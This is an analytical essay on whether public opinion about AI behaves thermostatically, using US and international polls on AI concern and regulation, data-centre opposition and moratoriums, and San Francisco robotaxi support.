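The first two years of Pew's series fit a common reaction, either to AI itself or to news about it, while the next three look like partisan sorting. A thermostatic model can explain why one party moves further than the other, since some people already want as much or as little as they can ask for. Movement in opposite directions is harder to explain this way. AI was spreading among Republicans' friends and colleagues too, so if Republicans had wanted the same amount of it throughout, their concern should have grown or stayed level. Their concern fell by 10 points, which suggests that many of them became more comfortable with the idea of widespread AI.

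Trump's support for AI is an obvious explanation for the fall in Republican concern, but the timing leaves room for doubt. Nearly all of the fall came between the 2023 survey and June 2025, and Biden was president for most of that time. If Republican concern was already falling by the autumn of 2024, Trump's return to the White House can't have started it.

Concern also only loosely indicates what people want from government. The Pew Research Center's questions about confidence are closer to policy, and the answers show even more sorting. The figures come from Pew surveys in 2024 and 2026.

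| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to distrust the government's ability to regulate AI. Two years later, Democrats were 13 points more likely to distrust it. The parties had moved 29 points relative to each other, but national distrust of the government had risen by only 5 points. National distrust of companies did not change, even though the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12.

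Democrats appear to have lost confidence in the current US government more than in regulation. In a Pew survey from March 2025, only 36% of them trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union. The European Union has a much broader AI law, so people who had turned against AI regulation in general would be unlikely to prefer its approach. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the European Union.

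Demand for regulation divides the parties less than trust does. Navigator Research found in October 2026 that 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more regulation of AI. If Republicans simply took their views from the president, they would be far less likely than independents to want more rules. Their answer could be a thermostatic reaction to the repeal of federal rules, but it could also come from fear of AI.

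The change in each party's answer would be more informative than its level. If both parties contributed about equally to the 6-point rise in Navigator's overall figure, the rise would look like a common reaction to policy or events. If it came entirely from Democrats, sorting would be the better explanation.

### If a Democrat takes the White House in 2029

A change of party in January 2029 would help to separate these explanations.

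| Explanation | Democrats | Republicans | National figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic thermostat | Want fewer additional rules once government tightens them | The same | Demand for more rules falls after policy changes |
| Implied thermostat | Want fewer additional rules because a Democrat is president | The same | Demand for more rules starts to fall before policy changes |
| Partisan sorting | Regain confidence in government and move towards the president's position | Lose confidence and move away from that position | Little or no change |

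If a Democratic president left the AI rules alone, public demand for regulation would stay the same under the classic model but fall under the implied thermostat, because people would assume that regulation was increasing. To test which is right, pollsters would need to ask about regulation after the inauguration but before the president's first significant decision on AI. They could have almost no time to do this, since a president can act immediately, as Trump did when he repealed Biden's order on his first day. A president who waited several months would allow a much better test.

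How sorting would affect demand for rules depends on what the new president says. A Democrat who campaigned for strict rules could lead other Democrats to want even more rules, while one who promoted AI as a source of growth might weaken their support for rules. Confidence in government is easier to predict. If it depends on which party is in charge, the gap between Democrats and Republicans should reverse again.

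Ordinary polls could easily detect such a reversal, because confidence moved by 9 points among Republicans and 20 among Democrats between 2024 and 2026. An implied thermostat would be far harder to detect. If opinion on AI moved at the average rate for business regulation, it would change by 1.6 points over a full term, which two random samples of about 13,000 people each would have a good chance of detecting. YouGov's survey on preemption was that large, but it used an opt-in panel rather than a random sample. A single alarming accident could also move opinion by much more than 1.6 points.

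### How much AI matters to voters

Wlezien and Soroka expect a thermostatic response only on issues that people care about, and until recently few Americans gave AI much priority. In Navigator's surveys, the share placing it among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, the largest increase for any issue tested. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose the cost of living, and the economy and health care each drew about twice as many people as AI.

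Gallup's long-running question about the most important problem facing the country is a more demanding measure. People have to name the problem in their own words, without a list that reminds them of AI. Navigator counts AI equally whether it is a person's first choice or their fifth. If the 21% who chose AI were spread evenly across the five places, about 4% of the public would put it first. But Gallup's question could understate worry about AI, since someone who fears losing their job to it may answer "the economy".

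Rising salience will help test the two theories against each other. If salience makes a public thermostatic, demand for AI rules should start to respond to policy now that more people care about the subject, and the weak results from 2023 to 2025 came too early to count for much. Atkinson and colleagues would expect attention alone to make little difference. Crime and Social Security matter a lot to Americans, yet opinion on them does not swing with the presidency, because the parties seldom offer clearly different policies. On Atkinson and colleagues' account, opinion on AI will become thermostatic only when voters can reliably tell which party wants more rules.

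## Do countries fit the pattern?

In American surveys, it is hard to separate reactions to the spread of AI from reactions to news about it, because AI and the news reach the whole country at about the same time. AI use and regulation vary much more between countries. In early 2026, the share of working-age people using AI ranged from 70% in the United Arab Emirates to 6% in Cambodia, and some governments had passed broad AI laws while others had none. But the longest-running international survey has recorded only one sudden change in opinion, between 2022 and 2023. Opinion has moved little since, although AI use has kept growing.

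### Why a ranking of countries proves little

The thermostatic model predicts how opinion changes within a country, but not which of two countries will be keener on AI, because that also depends on how much AI each public wants.

A single survey comparing countries can't show whether opinion responds to the spread of AI. Suppose that 40% of people in a rich country use AI and the public would prefer 30%, while in a poor country 15% use it and the public would prefer 25%. Relative preference (R) is −10 in the rich country and +10 in the poor one. The country with more AI has the lower R, which fits the thermostatic pattern, but the survey would rank the countries the same way if neither public ever changed its answer, however far AI spread.

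An analyst could just as easily make the opposite mistake and miss a thermostat that exists. Suppose AI use is 50% in the rich country and 10% in the poor one, while the levels people want are 70% and 15%. R is then +20 in the rich country and +5 in the poor one. Because the country with more AI also wants a larger increase, the analyst might conclude that there is no thermostat. But if use grows by 5 points in both countries and preferred levels stay the same, R falls to +15 and 0, as the model predicts.

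### The contrast between regions

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products and services make 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries, and excite only 29%, compared with an average of 51%. Britons also use AI much more than Indians or Brazilians do, which is consistent with people turning against AI as it spreads but doesn't prove that they do.

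Singapore is an obvious exception. About 63% of its working-age population uses AI, the second-highest share in the world, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the most optimistic countries.

Pew's international survey shows only a loose connection between AI use and concern about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement from about 33,000 people in 25 countries. The table compares the results for ten of those countries with estimates of AI use from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

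| Country | More concerned than excited, 2025 | Use AI, first half of 2025 | Use AI, early 2026 | Increase in use (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16% | 25.9% | 37.1% | 11.2 |
| France | 35% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 6.9 |
| Britain | 39% | 36.4% | 42.2% | 5.8 |
| Japan | 28% | 16.7% | 22.5% | 5.8 |
| United States | 50% | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 |
| Australia | 49% | 34.5% | 39.5% | 5.0 |
| Germany | 29% | 26.5% | 31.1% | 4.6 |
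| Italy | 50% | 25.8% | 30.2% | 4.4 |
| Brazil | 48% | 15.6% | 19.1% | 3.5 |
| India | 19% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.4 |

In the first half of 2025, about 26% of working-age people in South Korea, Italy and the United States used AI. Half of Italians and Americans were more concerned than excited about it, but only 16% of South Koreans were.

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if ranking countries by AI use gives the same order as ranking them by concern, and −1 if it gives the reverse order. For all 25 countries in the Pew survey, the rank correlation between AI use and concern is 0.30. With so few countries, a correlation below about 0.40 could easily be due to chance.

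The two surveys also give different results for Latin America. Ipsos counts it among the excited regions, but Brazil was one of the five most concerned countries in the Pew survey, and concern in Argentina (39%) and Mexico (35%) was also above the median of 34%. The surveys use different samples and different questions. Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately and often finds both in the same person, while Pew combines them in one question.

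### Other reasons why countries differ

Ipsos mostly interviews people online, whereas Pew interviewed people in person in Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and seven other countries. Microsoft estimates that only about 66% of people in the Global South have internet access. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be excited about AI, and that people with less education are generally more concerned. An online sample in a poorer country therefore tends to overstate enthusiasm.

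For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people through online panels in seven countries in December 2025. People with little education made up only 5% of the Indian sample. Weighting can only partly correct this, and some of them had to count for as much as 17 average respondents. More than half of the Indian respondents also failed a test of whether they were reading the questions carefully.

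Face-to-face surveys have a different problem, which is that many people in poorer countries have no opinion about AI. About a quarter of Indians gave no answer to Pew's question, and in India and Kenya fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. India's low concern partly reflects this lack of awareness. People who have barely heard of AI can't react to its spread, so the thermostatic model predicts no response there until awareness grows.

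Wealth and economic expectations probably explain some of the remaining differences. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers the survey's 2025 wave, suggests that excitement about AI depends on how people see their economic prospects. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, found that people in richer countries use AI much more. If people in rich countries are also gloomier about the future, those countries would have both heavy use and high concern even if neither affected the other. Van Hauwaert and colleagues had the same difficulty with American social spending, which rose almost in step with GDP.

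Trust in government varies even more than concern does. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indians trust their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Concern follows roughly the opposite pattern, at 19% in India, 50% in the United States and 47% in Greece. People might worry less about AI when they expect their government to control it, or people who like AI might be more trusting. But trust doesn't seem to explain demand for rules. In the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied, people who trusted their government were no more or less likely than others to think AI needs regulation.

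Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) links public trust in AI in the United Arab Emirates to the government's early use of it. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and used AI in public services for years before ChatGPT appeared. The report cites a 2025 survey in which about 67% of people there trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. If early use created that trust, this would be positive feedback, the opposite of a thermostatic response. However, Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in that account, and a single comparison can't show whether the trust came before or after the use.

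People in different countries use survey scales differently. In South Korea, 61% said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, against 38% in the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, and they attribute this to how people there tend to answer surveys.

Most of these differences would matter much less in a comparison of changes, because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out.

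### Did opinion change more where AI spread faster?

The proper test is to compare the growth in AI use in each country with the change in opinion over the same period. If people are reacting to deployment, concern should have risen most, or enthusiasm fallen most, where use grew fastest.

The figures for AI use come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product. It uses anonymous data from its own products, adjusted for device ownership, internet access and population. The levels are doubtful. Microsoft's figure for the United States in early 2026 was 31%, whereas Pew found that 49% of American adults used chatbots. Twelve West African countries, including Nigeria, have identical figures in all three periods, so Microsoft presumably estimated them as a group. If the errors stay about the same over time, changes in Microsoft's figures are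 more useful than the levels.

The Ipsos survey has the longest run of opinion data, with waves every year since 2022. The next table pairs four changes in opinion, from Ipsos and Pew, with changes in AI use over roughly the same period.

| Place and period | Use of AI | Opinion | Thermostatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2025–26 | Up from 36% to 42% | Excited: down from 37% to 29% | Yes |
| United States, 2025–26 | Up from 26% to 31% | More concerned than excited: up from 50% to 52% | Too small to tell |
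| International, 2024–25 | Weekly use in six countries up from 18% to 34% | More benefits than drawbacks: up from 55% to 59%; nervousness also up | Mixed |
| International, 2025–26 | World use up from 15% to 18% | Excited: 52%, then 51%; nervous: 53%, then 50% | No |

The weekly figures come from Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), and the share who see more benefits than drawbacks comes from Stanford HAI.

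Two countries and two overlapping averages are too few for a meaningful correlation, but the averages fit the theory poorly. Use in the six countries nearly doubled in a year, and the average share of people who told Ipsos they see more benefits than drawbacks rose. Nervousness then fell slightly as use grew further. Ipsos covered 30 countries in 2025 and 32 in 2026, but this change is very unlikely to have hidden a rise. If Ipsos kept the same 30 countries and nervousness there stayed the same, the share of nervous people in the two added countries would have to be about 20% or lower to produce the fall.

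The timing doesn't fit the theory any better. Ipsos concludes that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared. Concern in Pew's American surveys jumped at about the same time and then levelled off. People in Singapore and Thailand encounter very different amounts of AI in daily life, so if each public were reacting to the AI around it, opinion should have shifted at different times. A simultaneous jump is easier to explain as a response to one worldwide event.

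An average can hide countries that move in opposite directions, though. Britain's 8-point fall in excitement is too large to be chance in a survey of about 1,000 people a year. Ipsos suggests that AI may not be living up to the hype. This differs from a thermostatic response, which requires only a rise in the amount of AI. Disappointment lowers the preferred level (P*), so people would want less AI even if hardly anyone used it.

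### What ten countries could show

Even if the first table had a change in opinion for every row, ten countries would be too few to establish much. A rank correlation based on ten cases has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Suppose that each extra percentage point of AI use makes another half a point of the public nervous. The increases in the table differ by about 2 points on average, so their effects on nervousness would differ by only about 1 point. Sampling error in two surveys of 1,000 people would typically shift each country's result by about 2 points. The expected correlation would be roughly 0.45, so a researcher would probably fail to detect the effect. South Korea would also account for most of the result, because its increase in use was much larger than the others.

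The researcher would have to decide in advance whether to measure growth in points or as a percentage. AI use rose by 5.8 points in both Britain and Japan, but that was a 16% increase for Britain and about 34% for Japan.

Whether the increase in AI use is measured in percentage points or in per cent can change the answer. If attitudes drive use, countries that were less worried at the start of 2025 might have gone on to adopt AI faster. Across the 25 countries in the Pew survey, the rank correlation between concern in 2025 and the later increase in use is 0.09 in percentage points and −0.26 in per cent. The two correlations have opposite signs, though neither is distinguishable from zero.

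South Korea would be the most interesting country to survey again because Pew finished its interviews there by 26 April 2025, before most of the surge in use. Concern also had much room to rise, since 61% gave the middle answer. If South Koreans are reacting to deployment, their concern should have grown more since then than concern in Germany or Italy.

But the reasons for the surge complicate the prediction. Microsoft credits government policy, a craze for AI-generated images in the style of Studio Ghibli, and much better performance in Korean. On South Korea's university entrance exam, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT once scored 16, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. People want more of a product when it becomes more useful, so the amount of AI that South Koreans want may have risen along with their use of it. Concern could then stay at 16% even if public opinion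 were thermostatic.

The same problem arises wherever adoption is voluntary, because an increase in AI use is then partly a sign that people want more of it. Defence spending is different because government sets it, whether or not a particular citizen wants it. The closest equivalent for AI would be deployment that people don't choose, such as an employer's software for monitoring staff or a chatbot that replaces a benefits office.

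People already notice a good deal of such deployment. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the Reuters Institute asked people in the same six countries how often they thought various sectors use generative AI. On average 41% said "always or often", rising to 67% for search engines and 51% for news media. Optimists outnumbered pessimists about AI in search, the sector where people thought its use was most common, but were outnumbered by them about AI in the news. This is another comparison at one moment. Repeating both questions would show whether people's views of a sector worsen as they come to believe that it uses more AI.

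### Demand for rules where governments have legislated

The European Union and South Korea have passed broad AI laws, and Britain has not. If public opinion responds thermostatically to regulation, demand for more rules should have fallen in Germany and South Korea relative to Britain once people noticed the laws.

Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people in Germany and Britain on how strongly they agree that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, which lets us compare levels of support in the two countries.

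| Country | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| China | 5.59 |
| Britain | 5.54 |
| United States | 5.40 |
| Germany | 5.30 |
| Brazil | 5.28 |
| South Africa | 5.07 |
| India | 4.77 |

Agreement was 0.24 points higher in Britain than in Germany, with a margin of error of about 0.15 after allowing for the weighting. One would expect a gap in this direction if the European law had satisfied some of the demand in Germany. But Germans may have been less eager than Britons before the law existed. China, where the state controls AI closely, also had the highest average, which doesn't fit the pattern.

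The question also measures the wrong thing, because the answers are closer to a preferred level of regulation than to a relative preference for more or less of it. A German who thinks the European law is exactly right should still strongly agree that AI "requires regulation".

A real test requires asking people in all three places, before and after the laws took effect, whether there is too much or too little regulation. Britain, with no new law, could then serve as the comparison, as other states would for New York. Three countries would still be a very small sample, and a scandal in one of them could easily change opinion more than a law does.

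### German views of the proposed European rules

A German survey from June 2023 comes closer to measuring relative preference, because it included a question about particular rules. On behalf of the federal government, interviewers telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over and asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI and whether the EU's proposed rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

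Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a model that maps which answers depend on which others and estimates the probability of each combination. These are its estimates:

| View of the proposed EU rules | Share of people | Support legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 31.8% | 93.4% |
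| Appropriate | 48.9% | 92.2% |
| Too strict | 11.4% | 72.9% |
| Don't know | 7.9% | 87.6% |

Net support for going further than the EU proposed was about +20. Nearly half of Germans thought the proposal was about right, so their relative preference was zero.

Views of the proposal accounted for 32.9% of the variation in support for legal requirements, more than any other factor in the model. Voting intention came second, at 13.4%. Cremaschi and colleagues conclude that support depends strongly on whether people consider the policy adequate, which resembles the thermostatic idea. The table shows a narrower pattern. People who found the rules too weak or about right supported legal requirements almost equally, and only those who thought the rules too strict were noticeably less supportive.

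A yes-or-no question about legal requirements would therefore miss most of a thermostatic response. Suppose the EU tightened its proposal until it satisfied everyone who had called it too weak, and their support for legal requirements fell to the level of those already satisfied. Demand for stricter rules would disappear, but overall support for legal requirements would fall by only about 0.4 points (31.8% of people × a 1.2-point difference). A poll that asked only whether AI should have legal requirements would show about 90% support both before and after the change.

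Only 23% of Germans had heard of the EU's planned AI rules, yet 92% were willing to judge them. Whether people had heard of the rules accounted for just 0.1% of the variation in whether they thought them strict enough, while fear that AI could become uncontrollable accounted for 87.7%. About 48% of those who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable wanted stricter rules, compared with 14% of those who somewhat disagreed.

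This fits the American evidence that worry drives demand for regulation. Most Germans seem to have answered from a general feeling about AI, without comparing the proposal with the rules they wanted. They might pay more attention to rules in force than to a proposal in Brussels.

### What a single survey can prove

A single survey can test parts of the thermostatic model, such as whether people know what government is doing and whether those who believe that rules are strict want fewer additional ones. If neither were true, we would have little reason to expect demand to fall after a new law. But if beliefs about policy and demand for more of it are linked, either could influence the other, as with American defence spending.

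An experiment within a survey can establish causes, but only of what the researchers vary. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals differed at random in three ways:

- They aimed to protect people's safety or to promote innovation.
- Government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
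- The rules would be national or international.

A proposal was about 12 percentage points more likely to win if it put safety first. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Because the proposals' features were randomized, the 12-point difference can be attributed to the emphasis on safety.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weakest in India and China, where it was not statistically reliable. Germans cared about as much about safety as Britons and Americans, whose national governments had done less about it. If strict rules had reduced the German public's demand for safety, Germans should have cared less. However, nobody asked them to compare the proposals with existing law, so a German who was satisfied with the European rules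 could still prefer a safety-minded proposal to one that favoured innovation.

Lundgren and Tallberg see a mismatch between public preferences and policy, especially in the United States, where the government emphasises innovation and the public prefers safety. They expect governments that neglect safety to face more resistance. A thermostatic public would push back, but so would a public that always wants strong safety rules. The two publics would behave differently only after the government acted.

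Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to harm them personally preferred safety more strongly. They therefore expect preferences to change as people experience AI, and they compare AI with nuclear power, where accidents have strongly affected public opinion. Testing this prediction about P* would require repeating the survey.

The experiment suggested for American state laws would also work in these seven countries. Researchers would tell a random half of respondents in each country what their government had already done. If opinion is thermostatic, hearing this should lower demand for more rules in Germany, which has a broad law, and leave it unchanged or raise it in Britain, which has no such law. Differences between countries in how people answer surveys and in who is sampled would affect both halves of each country's respondents equally,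 so they could not produce that result.

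## Local opinion on data centres and driverless taxis

Unlike most AI deployment, data centres and driverless taxis arrive at specific places and times, so it is easier to tell whether public opinion is reacting to them. If people react against deployment itself, opposition should grow where companies build data centres or run driverless taxis, and fade where they stop. Americans turned sharply against data centres in 2025 and 2026, but San Franciscans warmed to driverless taxis as the cars spread through their city.

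### Polls on building one nearby

In August 2025, Heatmap Pro, a data service for the energy industry, asked registered voters whether they would support or oppose a data centre near their home. They split almost evenly, 43% to 42%. A year later, 75% opposed one. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that Heatmap Pro asked the question four times with the same wording.

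Other pollsters who repeated a question also found growing opposition. The table adds results from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and the POLITICO Poll. The last row pairs Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* with an earlier Rasmussen result that Rasley describes in *Data Centers*.

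| Pollster | Place asked about | First reading: opposed | Last reading: opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap Pro | Near where you live | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
| POLITICO | Within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |
| Annenberg | Your area | 49% (Feb–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
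| Rasmussen | Your community | 52% (July 2026) | 57% (November 2026) |

Embold Research, which ran the Heatmap Pro polls, is an arm of Change Research, so the two largest increases are not independent evidence. But Annenberg found a 12-point rise using a different method and a nationally representative sample.

The two polls differ on the level of opposition to data centres mostly because they offered different answer options. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* put opposition at 71% in March 2026, while Annenberg put it at 49%. Only Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction. Among those who took a side, opposition was about 70% in Annenberg's survey (49 of 70 percentage points) and 72% in Gallup's (71 of 98).

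These questions roughly measure relative preference (R), since they ask about adding a data centre to whatever is there already. But in a county with no data centre, someone who opposes the first one may want no change, in which case R is zero. A county must already have data centres before growing opposition to another suggests that people have had enough.

Very few of the people who changed their minds can have done so because a data centre opened nearby. CoStar's *New York becomes first state to pause new data center development* cites a Pew count of more than 1,500 data centres in planning, most of which nobody has yet had to live beside. Awareness of data centres spread faster than the data centres themselves. Change Research found that most voters in early 2025 had heard little or nothing about data centres being built in their communities. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’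 impact are more negative* (2026) reports that by January 2026, 67% of those who had heard a lot about data centres thought them mostly bad for home energy costs, against 42% of those who had heard a little. The pattern fits a public reacting to construction it has read about, though people may also look for news about something they already dislike.

Virginia allows a rough comparison between places that have data centres and places that don't. In a poll by the VCU Wilder School, 46% of Virginians agreed that the state should allow more data centres and 39% disagreed. Most people in northern Virginia, where the industry clusters, opposed allowing more, while rural Virginians were more open. This fits the thermostatic pattern, though northern Virginia is also more crowded, which could also explain the difference. Rural openness may not have lasted. In Heatmap Pro's national poll of August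 2026, rural voters who opposed data centres outnumbered those who supported them by 63 points.

Party doesn't explain the change well. In the same poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans, 65 among independents and 75 among Democrats. Democrats are the most opposed, as Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* also reports, but all three groups moved in the same direction. On general concern about AI, by contrast, Democrats and Republicans moved apart.

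### Cancelled projects and moratoriums

Developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026, according to Heatmap Pro figures that Axios cites. *Record opposition* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian technology site hi-tech.ua, reports at least 20 cancelled projects, worth about $41 billion. These figures are only a rough guide, because the article garbles the dates of a survey. Twenty would be about 1% of the 2,191 projects that Miklian inventoried in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026).

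Local governments have acted faster than states. Heatmap Pro counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had restricted or banned data centres by August 2026. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found at least one local pause in most states. Miklian found that restrictions were more common in counties next to one that had already adopted them. Counties with no recorded opposition tended to have less local media, which again suggests that news is what spreads.

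Fourteen state legislatures had considered moratoriums by June, according to Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Their efforts, and those of governors, had mixed results:

- **Maine.** Legislators passed a pause on centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it did not exempt a project at a former mill.
- **New York.** The legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June. Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower order in July instead, which covers projects above 50 megawatts, as Data Center Watch (2026), in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, explains. Her office said it would last up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order sets no such limit.
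- **Texas.** A moratorium began on 3 August, pending a state audit, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).
- **Oregon.** In October the governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, and all but one went against data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Miklian counts 42 measures, all of which went against data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters sided against development.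 More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so the votes took place largely where opponents were already organised, and the 77% is not an estimate of opinion elsewhere.

Under the thermostatic model, demand for restrictions should ease once government imposes them, for example through a moratorium. There is little sign of that yet. Opposition rose by 5 points between Rasmussen's first poll, taken just before New York's order, and its second, taken after the pauses in Texas and Oregon. Most respondents live in states without a pause, though, and construction continued. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a stricter bill was on its way to the governor in early December. The bill's supporters include many upstate residents and environmental groups, who are a poor guide to the median New Yorker. Nobody seems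 to have polled New Yorkers with the same question before and after the order.

### How much of the opposition is about AI?

Opponents of data centres seldom mention AI first. When Gallup asked them to give reasons in their own words, half named the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% named pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding and other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI.

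How people rank their grievances about data centres depends on how pollsters ask. When Climate Power (2026), a campaign group, gave people a list of effects and asked which concerned them most, 64% picked higher utility costs. Harvard researchers instead asked people what effects they expected a data centre to have, then calculated which expectations best predicted support. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that expected quality of life counted for twice as much as electricity prices. Both results can be right. Two-thirds of the Harvard sample expected prices to rise, and if many of those people supported data centres, that expectation would be a weak predictor of support.

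The worry about bills has a factual basis. In 2024 the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest approved 130 transmission projects, costing about $4.3 billion, solely to connect private data centres. A Union of Concerned Scientists analysis cited by NationofChange found that more than 95% of this cost went into charges that all customers pay.

Complaints about data centres' water use are weaker in some places. According to a podcast summary by Gradient Flow, many newer centres recycle their cooling water and may use less than a nearby golf course. But correcting the facts probably wouldn't win many people over, according to the summary, because objections about water are often really about distrust of the developer.

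Some of that distrust comes from secrecy. Local officials who had signed nondisclosure agreements could not tell residents who was building or how much power the site would need. Legislators in Virginia have proposed banning such agreements (The Commonwealth Times, *VCU POLL*, 2026), and Illinois's governor has asked for a law on them (Heatmap, 2026). In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2607091* (2026), 73% of voters supported a "bill of rights" that would include a say in the process and transparent agreements, and only 24% said they would stop a project from being built. Many opponents might therefore accept a data centre on better terms. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, similarly interprets earlier research as evidence of conditional acceptance.

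Wording experiments test the role of AI more directly. Change Research described data centres to some voters as powering technologies such as AI and to others as places that store and process data. Opposition to building them nationally was 55% with the first description and 51% with the second, and the wording made little difference to the local results. This is a minimum estimate of the effect of mentioning AI, since many people in the second group presumably knew that data centres power it. An Echelon Insights poll found a far larger gap among people aged 35 to 49, with 45% supporting a data centre in general and 26% supporting one used for AI. Those figures come from FXBG Advance's *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers*, a column that a data-centre company partly funds.

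Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that people who believe AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres, and that this gap is wider than for other kinds of building. Evidence on how opposition varies with AI use is less consistent. Annenberg found that 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month were opposed, compared with 60% of heavy users, while a Caltech survey found clearly more support among moderate and heavy users.

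This doesn't show that AI explains the *growth* of opposition. The people Annenberg interviewed twice turned against local data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI. Those who already disliked AI may have learned between the interviews that they could fight a data centre at a zoning hearing. If so, opposition should have risen mainly among people who were pessimistic about AI in the spring, which Annenberg could check.

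### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

In August 2023 California regulators allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours. The fire department had complained that stalled cars were getting in its way. In September GrowSF, a local political group founded by technology workers, found that 44% of the city's voters supported driverless taxis. By July 2025 the figure had risen to 67%.

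Some events in between were unfavourable. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and the state suspended Cruise's permits. In February 2024 a crowd burned a Waymo car in Chinatown. Waymo opened its service to everyone in the city in June 2024, and its cars became a common sight. Support rose by 23 points, whereas a thermostatic public would have wanted fewer driverless taxis as their number grew.

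National opinion improved much less. The motoring organisation AAA found that the share of American drivers afraid of riding in a self-driving car rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. Few of those drivers lived where they could take a driverless taxi. The two series aren't directly comparable, because people can fear riding in a driverless taxi without opposing the service, but the contrast suggests that local experience helped.

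People may have warmed to driverless taxis because they took a ride and liked it, or merely because they watched the cars stop at crossings for a year without incident. Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles*, studied the second possibility among cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing such cars. Those who had encountered one on the street expected greater safety benefits than those who hadn't. The study compared the two groups at a single time, so it has the same weakness as comparisons of chatbot users and non-users.

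The San Francisco trend rests on only two polls, both by a group friendly to the industry, and the first came at a bad moment. Cruise never resumed its service in the city, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding it, so voters in 2025 were judging a fleet without the company that had caused the most alarm. This change would raise the preferred level (P*) and could hide a thermostatic response, but any such response was much weaker than the effect of a service that worked.

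### The wind-farm comparison

Developers often hope that opposition to a project will fade once people have lived with it. Wind power is the usual precedent. Wolsink (2007), in *Wind power implementation*, used Dutch surveys to describe a U-shaped pattern in attitudes to wind power. Attitudes are very positive before a local project is proposed, become much more critical once it is, and turn positive again some time after the turbines start running.

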